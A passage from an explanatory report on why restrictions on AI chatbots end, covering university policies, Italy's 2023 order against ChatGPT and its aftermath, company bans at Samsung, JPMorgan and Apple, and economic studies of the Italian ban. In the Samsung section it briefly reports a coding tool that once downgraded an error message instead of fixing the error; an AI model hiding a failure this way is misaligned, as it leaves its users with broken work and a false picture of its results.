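These problems make the enforcement explanation more plausible for universities than for New York's schools, where the chancellor never mentioned circumvention. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Toronto and British Columbia have the same unreliable detectors and students with laptops, and both still prohibit AI by default. The University of Oxford also prohibits it by default for work that counts towards a grade, according to *Evaluation in the Age of AI*.

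### Supervised work and a new ban at Berkeley

A university can enforce a ban on AI much more easily when staff watch students work. One programming instructor interviewed for the *Barriers* study described a university with a "two-lane" policy based on this difference. Instructors there set the rules for supervised assessments, but they may not prohibit AI in take-home work. This is a reversal for take-home assignments because it overrides any teacher who would prefer a ban.

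LSE has moved partly towards supervised assessment. It called 2025–26 a "transition year" and asked departments to add observed assessment to its system of three options. In Ansari's sample, 21 of the 55 documents mention oral exams or checks on how students produced their work. Ansari concludes that the evidence supports testing students without AI in one part of a degree, alongside work where AI is allowed, but not a general return to exam halls.

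Supervised tests also matter because students can do better work with AI while learning less. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils. Those with unguided access to AI did much better than other pupils on mathematics practice problems, but scored lower on an exam taken without AI in the same session.

The University of California, Berkeley, law school acted on a similar worry in May 2026. It replaced its fairly lenient 2023 rules with a ban on AI in class assignments and all exams for its 1,120 students, according to The Law Reporters' *Berkeley School of Law Tightens AI Curbs as Debate Grows Over Chatbots* (2026) and California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). Students may not use AI even to brainstorm, correct grammar or translate their own writing into English, though they may use it for limited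 research.

One argument for UC Berkeley law school's AI policy, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026), is that lawyers without basic analytical skills can't tell when a chatbot's argument is good. Seth Chandler, a law professor in Houston, called the policy "awful" and urged other law schools not to copy it.

Berkeley's ban has exceptions as well. Professors may set different rules, according to TaxProf Blog, although Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026) describes this as a power to allow broader use in courses designed to teach AI fluency. The law school is stricter than the wider university, which leaves the choice to instructors. Like New York and Los Angeles schools, the law school tightened its rules after AI had become far more capable. Its students are about to enter a profession that is adopting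 AI quickly.

### Contracts with AI companies

Deals with AI companies helped end some bans. HKU and seven other universities in Hong Kong gave all staff and students access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft cloud service from September 2023, according to FutureCIO. At HKU this answered the objection that only some students could get the tools. It also gave the university control over data security, which it could not promise for outside products. Lingnan University, also in Hong Kong, reversed its own ban and bought a ChatGPT licence.

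But a university can have a contract for an AI system and still not let students use AI for a particular essay. LSE has approved Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for staff to use in teaching and marking, according to LSE's *Staff FAQs on the use of GenAI in teaching, learning and assessment*, but its departments can forbid students from using AI in assessments.

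## Italy's four-week order against ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, known as the Garante, acted against OpenAI itself, while schools and universities made rules for their own students and staff. Unlike New York's chancellor, the Garante also wrote down what had to change before it would lift the restriction, so readers can compare what it asked for with what it got.

### The order of 30 March 2023

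On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, and on 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an emergency order against OpenAI.

The Garante's press release described this data breach, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by an Italian news agency. That makes the breach look like one of the reasons for the ban, but the order itself does not mention it. Garante Privacy (2023) gives four other grounds:

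- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- What ChatGPT wrote about people was not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

OpenAI could deal with the first and last of these problems by changing its website. The other two concerned how it builds language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text and produce answers that are probable but not always true. If the Garante had insisted on a full solution to all four, ChatGPT might have remained unavailable in Italy for years.

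The order barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, under a power in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It did not tell anyone to block a website, but Il Foglio (2023) explained that, in practice, ChatGPT could no longer be accessible from Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and told the Garante it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

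Ignoring the order could have brought OpenAI a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and Italian law also provides for a prison sentence of three months to two years. But the block depended on the company's compliance, and Italians could get around it with a VPN.

### An emergency measure that one authority could lift

The Garante's rules let its president act alone in urgent cases. Such a measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April.

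The Garante made the decision without the Italian parliament or government, and it didn't need their permission to lift the restriction. That made the order almost as easy to undo as New York's school block. The main difference is that the Garante was applying a law, so it needed a legal reason to change course. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, it explained that the matter would no longer be urgent once OpenAI had made the required changes, and that the emergency restriction could then end while the investigation continued.

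Some critics doubted that the matter had ever been urgent. Carlo Blengino, writing on a mailing list run by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, pointed out that the order did not explain why the president had to act without the board. He also thought that such measures were useless and would harm Italy.

Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate. He argued that nearly all online services raise privacy questions, and he worried about the order's effect on Italian businesses. Salvini had no authority over the Garante, which is independent of the government, and there is no direct evidence that his criticism shortened the ban.

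### What the Garante asked for and what OpenAI did

On 3 April, four days after the order, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. Its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company sent letters on the next two days. On 11 April the board set its nine conditions, giving OpenAI until 30 April to meet the first seven and longer for the other two.

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of six legal bases, including consent, the need to carry out a contract, and the company's "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against people's rights. In the fifth condition, the Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as a basis for training, and to choose between consent and legitimate interest.

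The table compares Garante Privacy's list of conditions with OpenAI's responses. The responses come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision that fined the company.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how training uses people's data, including people who don't use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy and help pages about training |
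| 2. Let people who don't use ChatGPT object to the use of their data | Added an online form for Europeans |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
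| 5. Base training on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that turns away minors, based on the age they declare | Turned away under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said they had a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
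| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI's letter reporting that it had met the first seven conditions is also dated 28 April, so the Garante can't have had long to test the changes unless OpenAI had shared them earlier. The Garante acknowledged "the steps forward" and said its inquiry would continue, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

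OpenAI went beyond the Garante's conditions by opening its objection and opt-out forms to users across Europe, since the conditions covered only people connecting from Italy. But its age gate was weaker than the seventh condition required. That condition called for a gate that would exclude all minors, and according to the press release of 12 April, new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI let teenagers in if they ticked a box about their parents. The Garante let ChatGPT return anyway, and in 2024 it counted this age gate in OpenAI's favour.

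### The two conditions left for later

Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI still had to introduce age verification and run the information campaign when the service returned. By then, the company had less incentive to meet these two conditions.

OpenAI more or less kept its promise on age verification. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, it told the Garante that Yoti would check ages. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three methods: an estimate from a selfie, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti put the average error of its selfie estimates at 1.79 years, so some 12-year-olds could easily pass for 13. OpenAI used the system only in Italy, which suggests that it would not have introduced the checks then without the Garante's demand.

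The campaign went badly. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica* carried an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The company also published a web page and offered to make a video with the Garante. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly because it had not agreed to any of this in advance. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, but in June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach enough people.

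The Garante could have restricted ChatGPT again, but it fined OpenAI 17 months later instead. A second ban would have been a harsh response to a weak advertising campaign, particularly as ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy in March 2023. So the Garante gave up most of its leverage when it let the service return, before OpenAI had to run the campaign, which was meant to reach people who had never used ChatGPT.

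### Retreat or success

The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) described ChatGPT's return as a U-turn by the Garante, and there is a good case for this reading. In March the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. In April it let the company name a basis and said it would check later whether the choice was valid. It did not ask OpenAI to delete any data or retrain a model, so Italians returned to a service built on the same data that had prompted the objection.

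The Garante also left the accuracy problem unsolved. People could now ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, but ChatGPT could still generate new ones. In its 2024 decision, the Garante described the legal question of inaccurate output as far from resolved. If the ban was meant to last until all four problems were solved, it ended too early.

The opposite view is that the ban worked. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the order changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people within weeks, and that OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily. On 30 March, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and told non-users nothing about training, and people of any age could sign up without an age check. A month later, OpenAI had at least formally changed all of this.

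The ban probably had less effect than that argument implies. OpenAI told the Garante that its lawyers had begun documenting a legitimate interest in January 2023 and that it had put an opt-out form online in February. Its privacy policy had mentioned legitimate interests since 14 March. The Garante thought the wording was too vague and had come too late, but OpenAI had already started making changes of this kind. The order seems to have sped up some changes and caused others, such as the age gate and the notice for non-users.

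The two readings differ more over 11 April, when the Garante set its conditions, than over 28 April, when it suspended the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had done most of what the Garante had asked, so the Garante suspended the order as it had agreed to. If the Garante retreated, it did so earlier, by setting conditions that were much easier to meet than its original objections. OpenAI could meet most of them within three weeks by adding new notices and forms, and the Garante left the harder questions to an investigation with no deadline.

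Of the explanations for why bans end, reduced risk fits Italy best, though only part of the risk had fallen. OpenAI's willingness to negotiate also mattered. When a restriction targets one company for reasons it can address, the company has both a motive and a way to get the restriction lifted. New York's school block gave OpenAI no such way, because changing its privacy policy would not have stopped pupils from cheating.

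### The fine and the court ruling

The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges in January 2024. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover, and published the decision in December.

The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for failing to identify a legal basis before launch, giving people too little information and not checking users' ages. Another €5.68 million was for the inadequate campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March bug to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the bug to the Irish regulator instead and assumed it would tell the other regulators. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

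When it fined OpenAI, the Garante did not decide whether the company could lawfully train on personal data. It found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before ChatGPT's launch. It referred the complaint about accuracy and the question of whether legitimate interest was a valid basis to Ireland, because OpenAI by then had a recognised base there.

The fine was later cancelled because of that Irish base. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company established in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, even about its conduct in other EU countries. OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante believed it could still punish violations that had ended by then.

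On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision, including the six-month campaign. It had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary was recognised, whether or not the violations had ended. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

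Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can take up the alleged violations. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, predicts that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that it probably cannot, because its authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched. If that is right, no regulator may be able to punish OpenAI for what it did before that base existed. The Garante could have appealed, but Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), lists no step after the judgment.

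The four-week emergency order had more effect than the fine that followed it. It led OpenAI to make changes within a month. The fine took 19 months to issue, and a court cancelled it before OpenAI had to pay.

The ruling would make an order like the one of March 2023 harder to impose on OpenAI today, although it did not concern that order. Ireland is now the lead regulator, so the Garante would normally have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. That procedure limits a national measure to three months, so a second Italian ban on ChatGPT would probably have a fixed end date from the start.

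### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante has used the same power against two other chatbots. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it restricted Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In January 2025 it restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just become popular worldwide.

Luka agreed to make changes, and in June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on conditions, much as it had done for OpenAI. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025 but did not block Replika again. When the Garante asked DeepSeek's owners what data they collected, however, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and imposed its restriction two days after announcing its questions.

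| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Company's response | Agreed to changes | Offered talks within four days | Denied that EU law applied |
| Outcome | Conditional lifting, June 2023 | Conditional lifting, April 2023 | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Length | Just under five months | 29 days | More than 13 months by March 2026 |

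The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes DeepSeek's continued exclusion to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The table supports this explanation, since DeepSeek refused to negotiate and the two companies that did negotiate got their services back. The same authority made all three decisions under the same law, so they are easier to compare than, say, a school block and a bank's ban.

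But three cases are too few to separate the effect of cooperation from the effects of other differences between them. Western governments had security concerns about DeepSeek because it is Chinese, so an Italian minister had less reason to defend it than ChatGPT. Italians who lost access to DeepSeek could also switch to several similar chatbots, which was harder when ChatGPT became unavailable in 2023. These differences made the DeepSeek ban easier to keep, whatever DeepSeek's owners did.

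Cooperation also can't explain why Replika's restriction lasted almost five times as long as ChatGPT's. OpenAI may have moved faster, or the Garante may have felt more pressure over a product with far more users. A company's cooperation seems to have been necessary for the Garante to lift a ban, but other things affected how long the talks took.

Cooperation can even prolong a restriction, as two Irish cases show. In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish regulator to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It started training on them only in May 2025, after adding clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. The same regulator took the social network X to court in August 2024, and X then made a permanent commitment to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok.

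These restrictions dealt with training data, which the Italian deal had mostly left alone. They were also less visible to users. Facebook stayed available in Ireland while Meta waited, whereas Italians who opened ChatGPT in April 2023 found it blocked. This may be partly why Meta's pause could last nearly a year without a minister calling for its end.

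## Company bans on chatbots and what replaced them

The companies that blocked ChatGPT in 2023 worried, as Italy's Garante did, about what OpenAI would do with the data it received. But a company could address that worry itself by buying a version of the chatbot with stricter terms or building its own. Samsung, JPMorgan and Apple each did one or both, and none is known to have since allowed staff to use the ordinary public chatbots.

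### Samsung's leaks and ban

Samsung banned ChatGPT after first letting staff in its chip division use it. Their access began on 11 March 2023, according to the timeline in AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768*. In less than 20 days the division found three leaks, two of equipment information and one of the contents of a meeting, according to a Korean news report that Dissent (2023) posted in translation in *Concerns turned into reality*.

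*Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes how one employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT could write the minutes. These are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so Samsung could expect more leaks as long as its staff had access.

The company first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English. Employees could still ask for help, but they could no longer paste in a long program or a meeting transcript. On 1 May it sent staff a memo banning all use of generative AI for work and warned that it could fire them for breaking its security rules. By 4 May it had revised the memo to call the ban temporary, and it promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

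### From one in-house model to three outside ones

Until June 2026, Samsung employees were allowed to use only the company's own generative AI model, Gauss, according to 조 (2026), in *이재용 "조직 송두리째 바꿔라"… 삼성 AI 전면 도입*, a report in a Korean business newspaper. Early that year Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told about 2,000 executives to treat the moment as their last chance to recover, and to innovate even if they had to buy AI from outside. He himself reportedly gave the order to unblock the outside services.

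Samsung had 2,500 employees test ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in April and May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. The division that makes phones and appliances then allowed all three from 12 June. Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* that Samsung still planned to develop detailed rules for different jobs and a security framework.

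Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a contract for ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, a coding agent. The contract covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including the chip engineers, and everyone in the phone and appliance division worldwide.

Those engineers may even have got outside AI before their colleagues in the phone division. Nam wrote on 11 June that the chip division had no final schedule for outside services, but Song (2026), in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'*, reported a day later that it was already using Claude. By August, Samsung's chip-design business was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*. The tool still made some serious mistakes, and once downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error. The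 37-month figure for Samsung's ban is right for the phone and appliance division, but the chip division's ban may have ended a little earlier, on an unannounced date.

### Why Samsung's ban lasted three years

Better data terms can't explain when Samsung's ban ended, because OpenAI began offering them before the ban started. In the last week of April 2023, OpenAI announced that users could opt out of letting it train on their conversations, and that business subscribers would be opted out automatically. JPMorgan found an arrangement it could accept by the summer of 2024, almost two years before Samsung did.

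Part of the explanation is that Samsung had more to lose. South Korea classes some chip designs and processes as "national core technologies", and an industry official told Song that chipmakers were highly sensitive to sending any information to outside servers. A promise not to train on the data doesn't address that concern, because the data still goes to an outside server. SK Hynix, Korea's other large chipmaker, was also still restricting outside AI in June 2026. Its chief executive said it would start with work unrelated to core technologies.

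But secrecy doesn't explain why refrigerator marketers had to wait at least as long as chip engineers. For them, the in-house model, Gauss, probably mattered more. Staff who could already use it to summarise a document lost less under the ban than staff with no chatbot, so they had less reason to press for the ban to end.

The leaks probably also made managers cautious. Anyone who proposed allowing ChatGPT again had to explain why the result would be better than in March 2023, when allowing it had led to three leaks in under three weeks. New York's schools chancellor had no such incident to explain when he lifted his district's block.

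If Lee did give the order himself, he could presumably have ended the ban at any time in the previous three years. A restriction that a single official can undo can therefore still last for years.

### JPMorgan and Apple

JPMorgan replaced ChatGPT with LLM Suite, a portal through which staff could use other companies' models, starting with OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) quoted an internal memo that described it as "the firm's ChatGPT-like product". The bank extended access in stages. By August 2024 more than 60,000 of its roughly 313,000 employees had access, according to NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*. That was about one in five, so most staff waited longer than the 18 months usually given as the length of the restriction.

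Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan's chief data officer, said the bank originally restricted chatbots because its data gave it an advantage over other banks, and it did not want an outside company to train a model on that data. The portal let staff use the model while keeping the data protected. JPMorgan probably moved faster than Samsung in part because it rented a model, whereas Samsung spent years developing its own. The bank stayed more cautious about AI that deals directly with customers, because a chatbot can give them bad information even when an agreement protects the bank's data.

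Apple's restriction of May 2023 applied only to "some workers", according to the Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) summarised. It also covered GitHub Copilot, a program that helps write code. In November 2025 Apple gave employees an internal assistant called Enchanté, which runs Apple's own models along with Claude and Gemini, either on the employee's computer or on private servers. MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026) lists ideas, development, proofreading and general-knowledge questions among its uses. According to an Apple memo described by 9to5Mac, staff may use it for everyday tasks as well as for testing.

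That was 30 months after the restriction, but some of Apple's staff had AI tools sooner. The restriction never covered everyone, and Apple had other internal chatbots before Enchanté, including one for testing a new version of its voice assistant, Siri. There is no report that Apple has lifted the 2023 rule on ChatGPT. Despite its caution about its own secrets, the company had announced by the summer of 2024 that it would build OpenAI's models into the software on its customers' devices.

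### Reported bans that were only limits

Journalists in 2023 often described milder rules as bans. On 16 May that year, HR Brew corrected the headline of *These companies have banned or limited ChatGPT at work*, having originally written that all the companies on its list had banned the chatbot. Accenture, for example, barred staff from using generative AI while coding and from uploading company or client data without permission, but allowed other uses.

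The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's engineers were supposed to take coding questions to an internal tool, but a company spokesman told HR Brew that employees "are allowed to use ChatGPT". Amazon had warned staff against sharing confidential information after noticing that some of the chatbot's answers resembled internal data. The accounting firm PwC's Australian arm encouraged staff to experiment with ChatGPT in their own time, but forbade them to give it client data or rely on its output for work, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees*.

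Other companies did block chatbots, but their blocks involved little judgement about AI. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs blocked ChatGPT through automatic controls that apply to many kinds of outside software. Northrop Grumman, a weapons maker, blocked outside tools until it had vetted them. If it then allowed a tool that passed, it would be applying that policy rather than reversing it.

### What an enterprise version changes

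The companies publicly explained their bans mostly as a way to protect data. A Deutsche Bank spokesman told HR Brew that its block was about preventing leaks, "rather than a view on how useful the tool is". Verizon feared losing control of customer information and source code. Bank of America also had a regulatory motive, since US regulators had recently imposed more than $2 billion in fines over bank staff's use of unmonitored messaging apps.

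When an employee pastes a document into a public chatbot, the supplier keeps a copy, which hackers or a bug could expose. The supplier may also train a model on the text, and the model might later repeat parts of it to a stranger. The employer may have no record of what left the company.

Enterprise versions reduce much of this risk. The contract normally forbids the supplier from training on the employer's data, and the employer can control who uses the chatbot and how. OpenAI's announcement lists data protection, user management and security controls among the features Samsung is buying. Apple reduces the risk further by running models on its own machines or on private servers, so it relies less on a supplier's promise.

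These arrangements leave some risk, and companies don't always insist on the protection available to them. Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026) reports that 81% of organisations consider their AI suppliers open about how they handle data, but only 55% require a contract that settles who owns the data and who is liable for it. The rest may be relying on the supplier's goodwill or its standard terms.

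Because the company objected to one way of using AI, it could keep the old rule and add an exception. Samsung engineers may now give source code to an approved service, but the company has not said they may paste it into a free chatbot account. On this view, the 2023 bans lasted until there was a safer product and in part continue, so they did not fail. The same solution would not work for a frontier model whose own abilities were the danger, because a contract about data would not make the model less capable.

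### How many companies banned AI, and how many employees ignored the rules

The most widely quoted figure on company bans comes from Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024). Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries or regions. Of these, 27% said their organisation had banned generative AI at least temporarily. Lesser limits were much more common, with 63% reporting restrictions on the data staff could enter and 61% on the tools they could use.

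Cisco's 2026 study, based on a September 2025 survey of more than 5,200 professionals, has no figure for bans among its key findings. The closest recent measure is from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which surveyed 681 of them in Europe in February 2026. It found that 82% of organisations had formally permitted AI at work, according to Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026). The other 18% must include organisations with no rule at all, so outright bans were probably well below Cisco's earlier figure of 27%. The two samples are too different to measure the fall, and an organisation that permits one approved assistant may still block all the others.

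Companies have also been quicker to permit AI than to write detailed rules for it. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025.

Surveys of employees give very different estimates of how many use AI without approval. MarketingProfs reports one by Cybernews, a security news site. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers another from the polling platform Pollfish. Williams (2026), in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, reports one by BlackFog, a security company that benefits when employers worry about leaks.

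| Survey | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | August 2025 | 59% use AI tools their employer has not approved |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to a third use AI without oversight from the IT department |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in Britain and the US | Published January 2026 | 49% use AI tools their employer has not approved |
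| Pollfish | 1,020 employees | May 2026 | 76% use AI tools they found themselves |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions asked. An employee can find a tool without breaking any rule, and in the Pollfish survey 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. The polling company Gallup has no security product to sell, but it didn't ask about approval. The HR Digest reported that, in Gallup's survey for the last quarter of 2025, 46% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 38% said their organisation had adopted it. So at least 8% of employees, or about one AI user in six, were using it without knowing that their employer had adopted it.

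The Cybernews survey is the most useful of the four for judging bans because it asked about approval and managers. Among those using unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. Many rules against AI may therefore have gone unenforced even though they formally remained in place. Journal of Accountancy, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 52% of employees had approved tools at work but only 33% said these fully met their needs, so providing approved tools evidently doesn't end unapproved use by itself.

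However, employees who get around a company's ban weaken it less than one might conclude from these numbers. Before Northrop Grumman's block, one of its employees used ChatGPT to ask general questions about code, and then wrote the code himself. Someone could do the same on a phone without revealing much. It is harder to move a large file of source code from a locked-down work computer to a phone, and companies fear that kind of leak most. A ban that some employees evade can still prevent the worst leaks, so a company has a reason to keep it.

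### Whether competition forced companies to reopen

When Korean companies changed their policies in 2026, Samsung said it wanted to strengthen its global competitiveness, and the chairman of SK Group, which owns SK Hynix, described the change as a matter of "survival". JPMorgan was under some pressure too, because its rival Morgan Stanley had already given its financial advisers two tools built on OpenAI's models.

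Samsung was already under severe competitive pressure when it imposed the ban. In the quarter before May 2023, its profit fell 95% from a year earlier and its chip division lost $3.4 billion. Pressure from rivals was therefore not enough to keep it from banning AI. Samsung was also not catching up with its closest Korean rival in AI use in 2026, because SK Hynix still restricted it.

In early 2023 ChatGPT could help fix a program, but by 2026 coding agents could write and test one, so a company that relied on a weaker in-house model gave up more than it would have in 2023. The competition argument is more convincing in this form, and it fits Samsung's stated wish to stop relying only on its own AI. But Samsung also had commercial ties to OpenAI, having signed a letter of intent in October 2025 to supply it with memory chips, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT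 Enterprise customer*. No source reports that this influenced the decision, though it gave Samsung another reason to welcome OpenAI as a supplier.

SK Hynix is an example of how one company's decision can put pressure on another. On 11 June, two days after Samsung announced that all its affiliates would permit outside AI, SK Hynix's chief executive said his company was considering Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. He may have planned this already, but a strict policy would have been harder to defend once Samsung had abandoned its own.

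Fear of falling behind seems to have mattered more than any measured loss. None of these companies published an estimate of the losses from its ban, and the best measurements of lost output come from Italy's ban. In ISACA's worldwide poll, only 22% of respondents said the return on AI had met or exceeded expectations. Companies were opening up to AI before most could show that it was worth the money, so a restriction may end because managers believe their rivals are gaining from AI, whether or not they are.

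## What studies of the Italian ban measured

Italy's order gave economists a natural experiment that the school and company bans did not. The whole country lost ChatGPT with almost no notice, while people doing the same work in France or Spain kept it. Several teams have used this difference to estimate the losses the ban caused. Some also looked at how many Italians got around it, so their results help test two explanations for why bans end: that nobody can enforce them, and that people lose too much by doing without the tool.

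### How the comparisons work

Easter fell nine days after OpenAI blocked Italian users, and many would have worked less around then anyway, so comparing their work before and during the ban would be misleading. A method called difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change among similar people in other countries.

Suppose Italian programmers made 50 code changes a week before the ban and 42 during it, while French programmers went from 40 to 37. The Italians' output fell by 8 and the French programmers' by 3. If the Italians' output would also have fallen by 3 without the ban, the ban reduced it by the other 5, or 10% of its earlier level. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes their output would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the groups' output changed by similar amounts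 in the weeks before the ban.

Synthetic control is useful when the data cover whole countries and no single country is a good match for Italy. Researchers combine several countries into an artificial Italy that follows the real one closely until the ban. If the artificial Italy then scores 30 on some index and the real one scores 70, the estimated effect of the ban is 40 points.

### Three studies of programmers

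The main studies all use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every change to a public project, so researchers can see what Italian programmers did each day.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported the first results while the ban was still in force. Its authors, Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban with the same days a week earlier and concluded that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by around 50%.

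That figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The paper's three other measures of activity did not change significantly for these users, and no measure did for users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the Wednesday.

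The same economists replaced that paper a year later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used a much larger sample and four working days on each side of the ban. The economists found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests that programmers work through).

In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often got code wrong and that beginners were the least able to notice. They cite an experiment in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have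 been a distraction.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners. They followed users for 16 weeks and added up the projects those users started, the code changes they made and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. In Italy, this total fell by 6.4% over the four weeks of the ban, or by 8.7% in the first week alone. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

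| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period of the ban studied | First two working days, then the next three | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, in one group | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
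| Beginners | Unclear | Output up | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in output. Once ChatGPT returned, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than before the ban.

### Why the results differ

Bonabi and colleagues reasonably argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But this doesn't explain the disagreement, because their own estimates show the largest fall in the first week, when the 2024 paper found no overall change.

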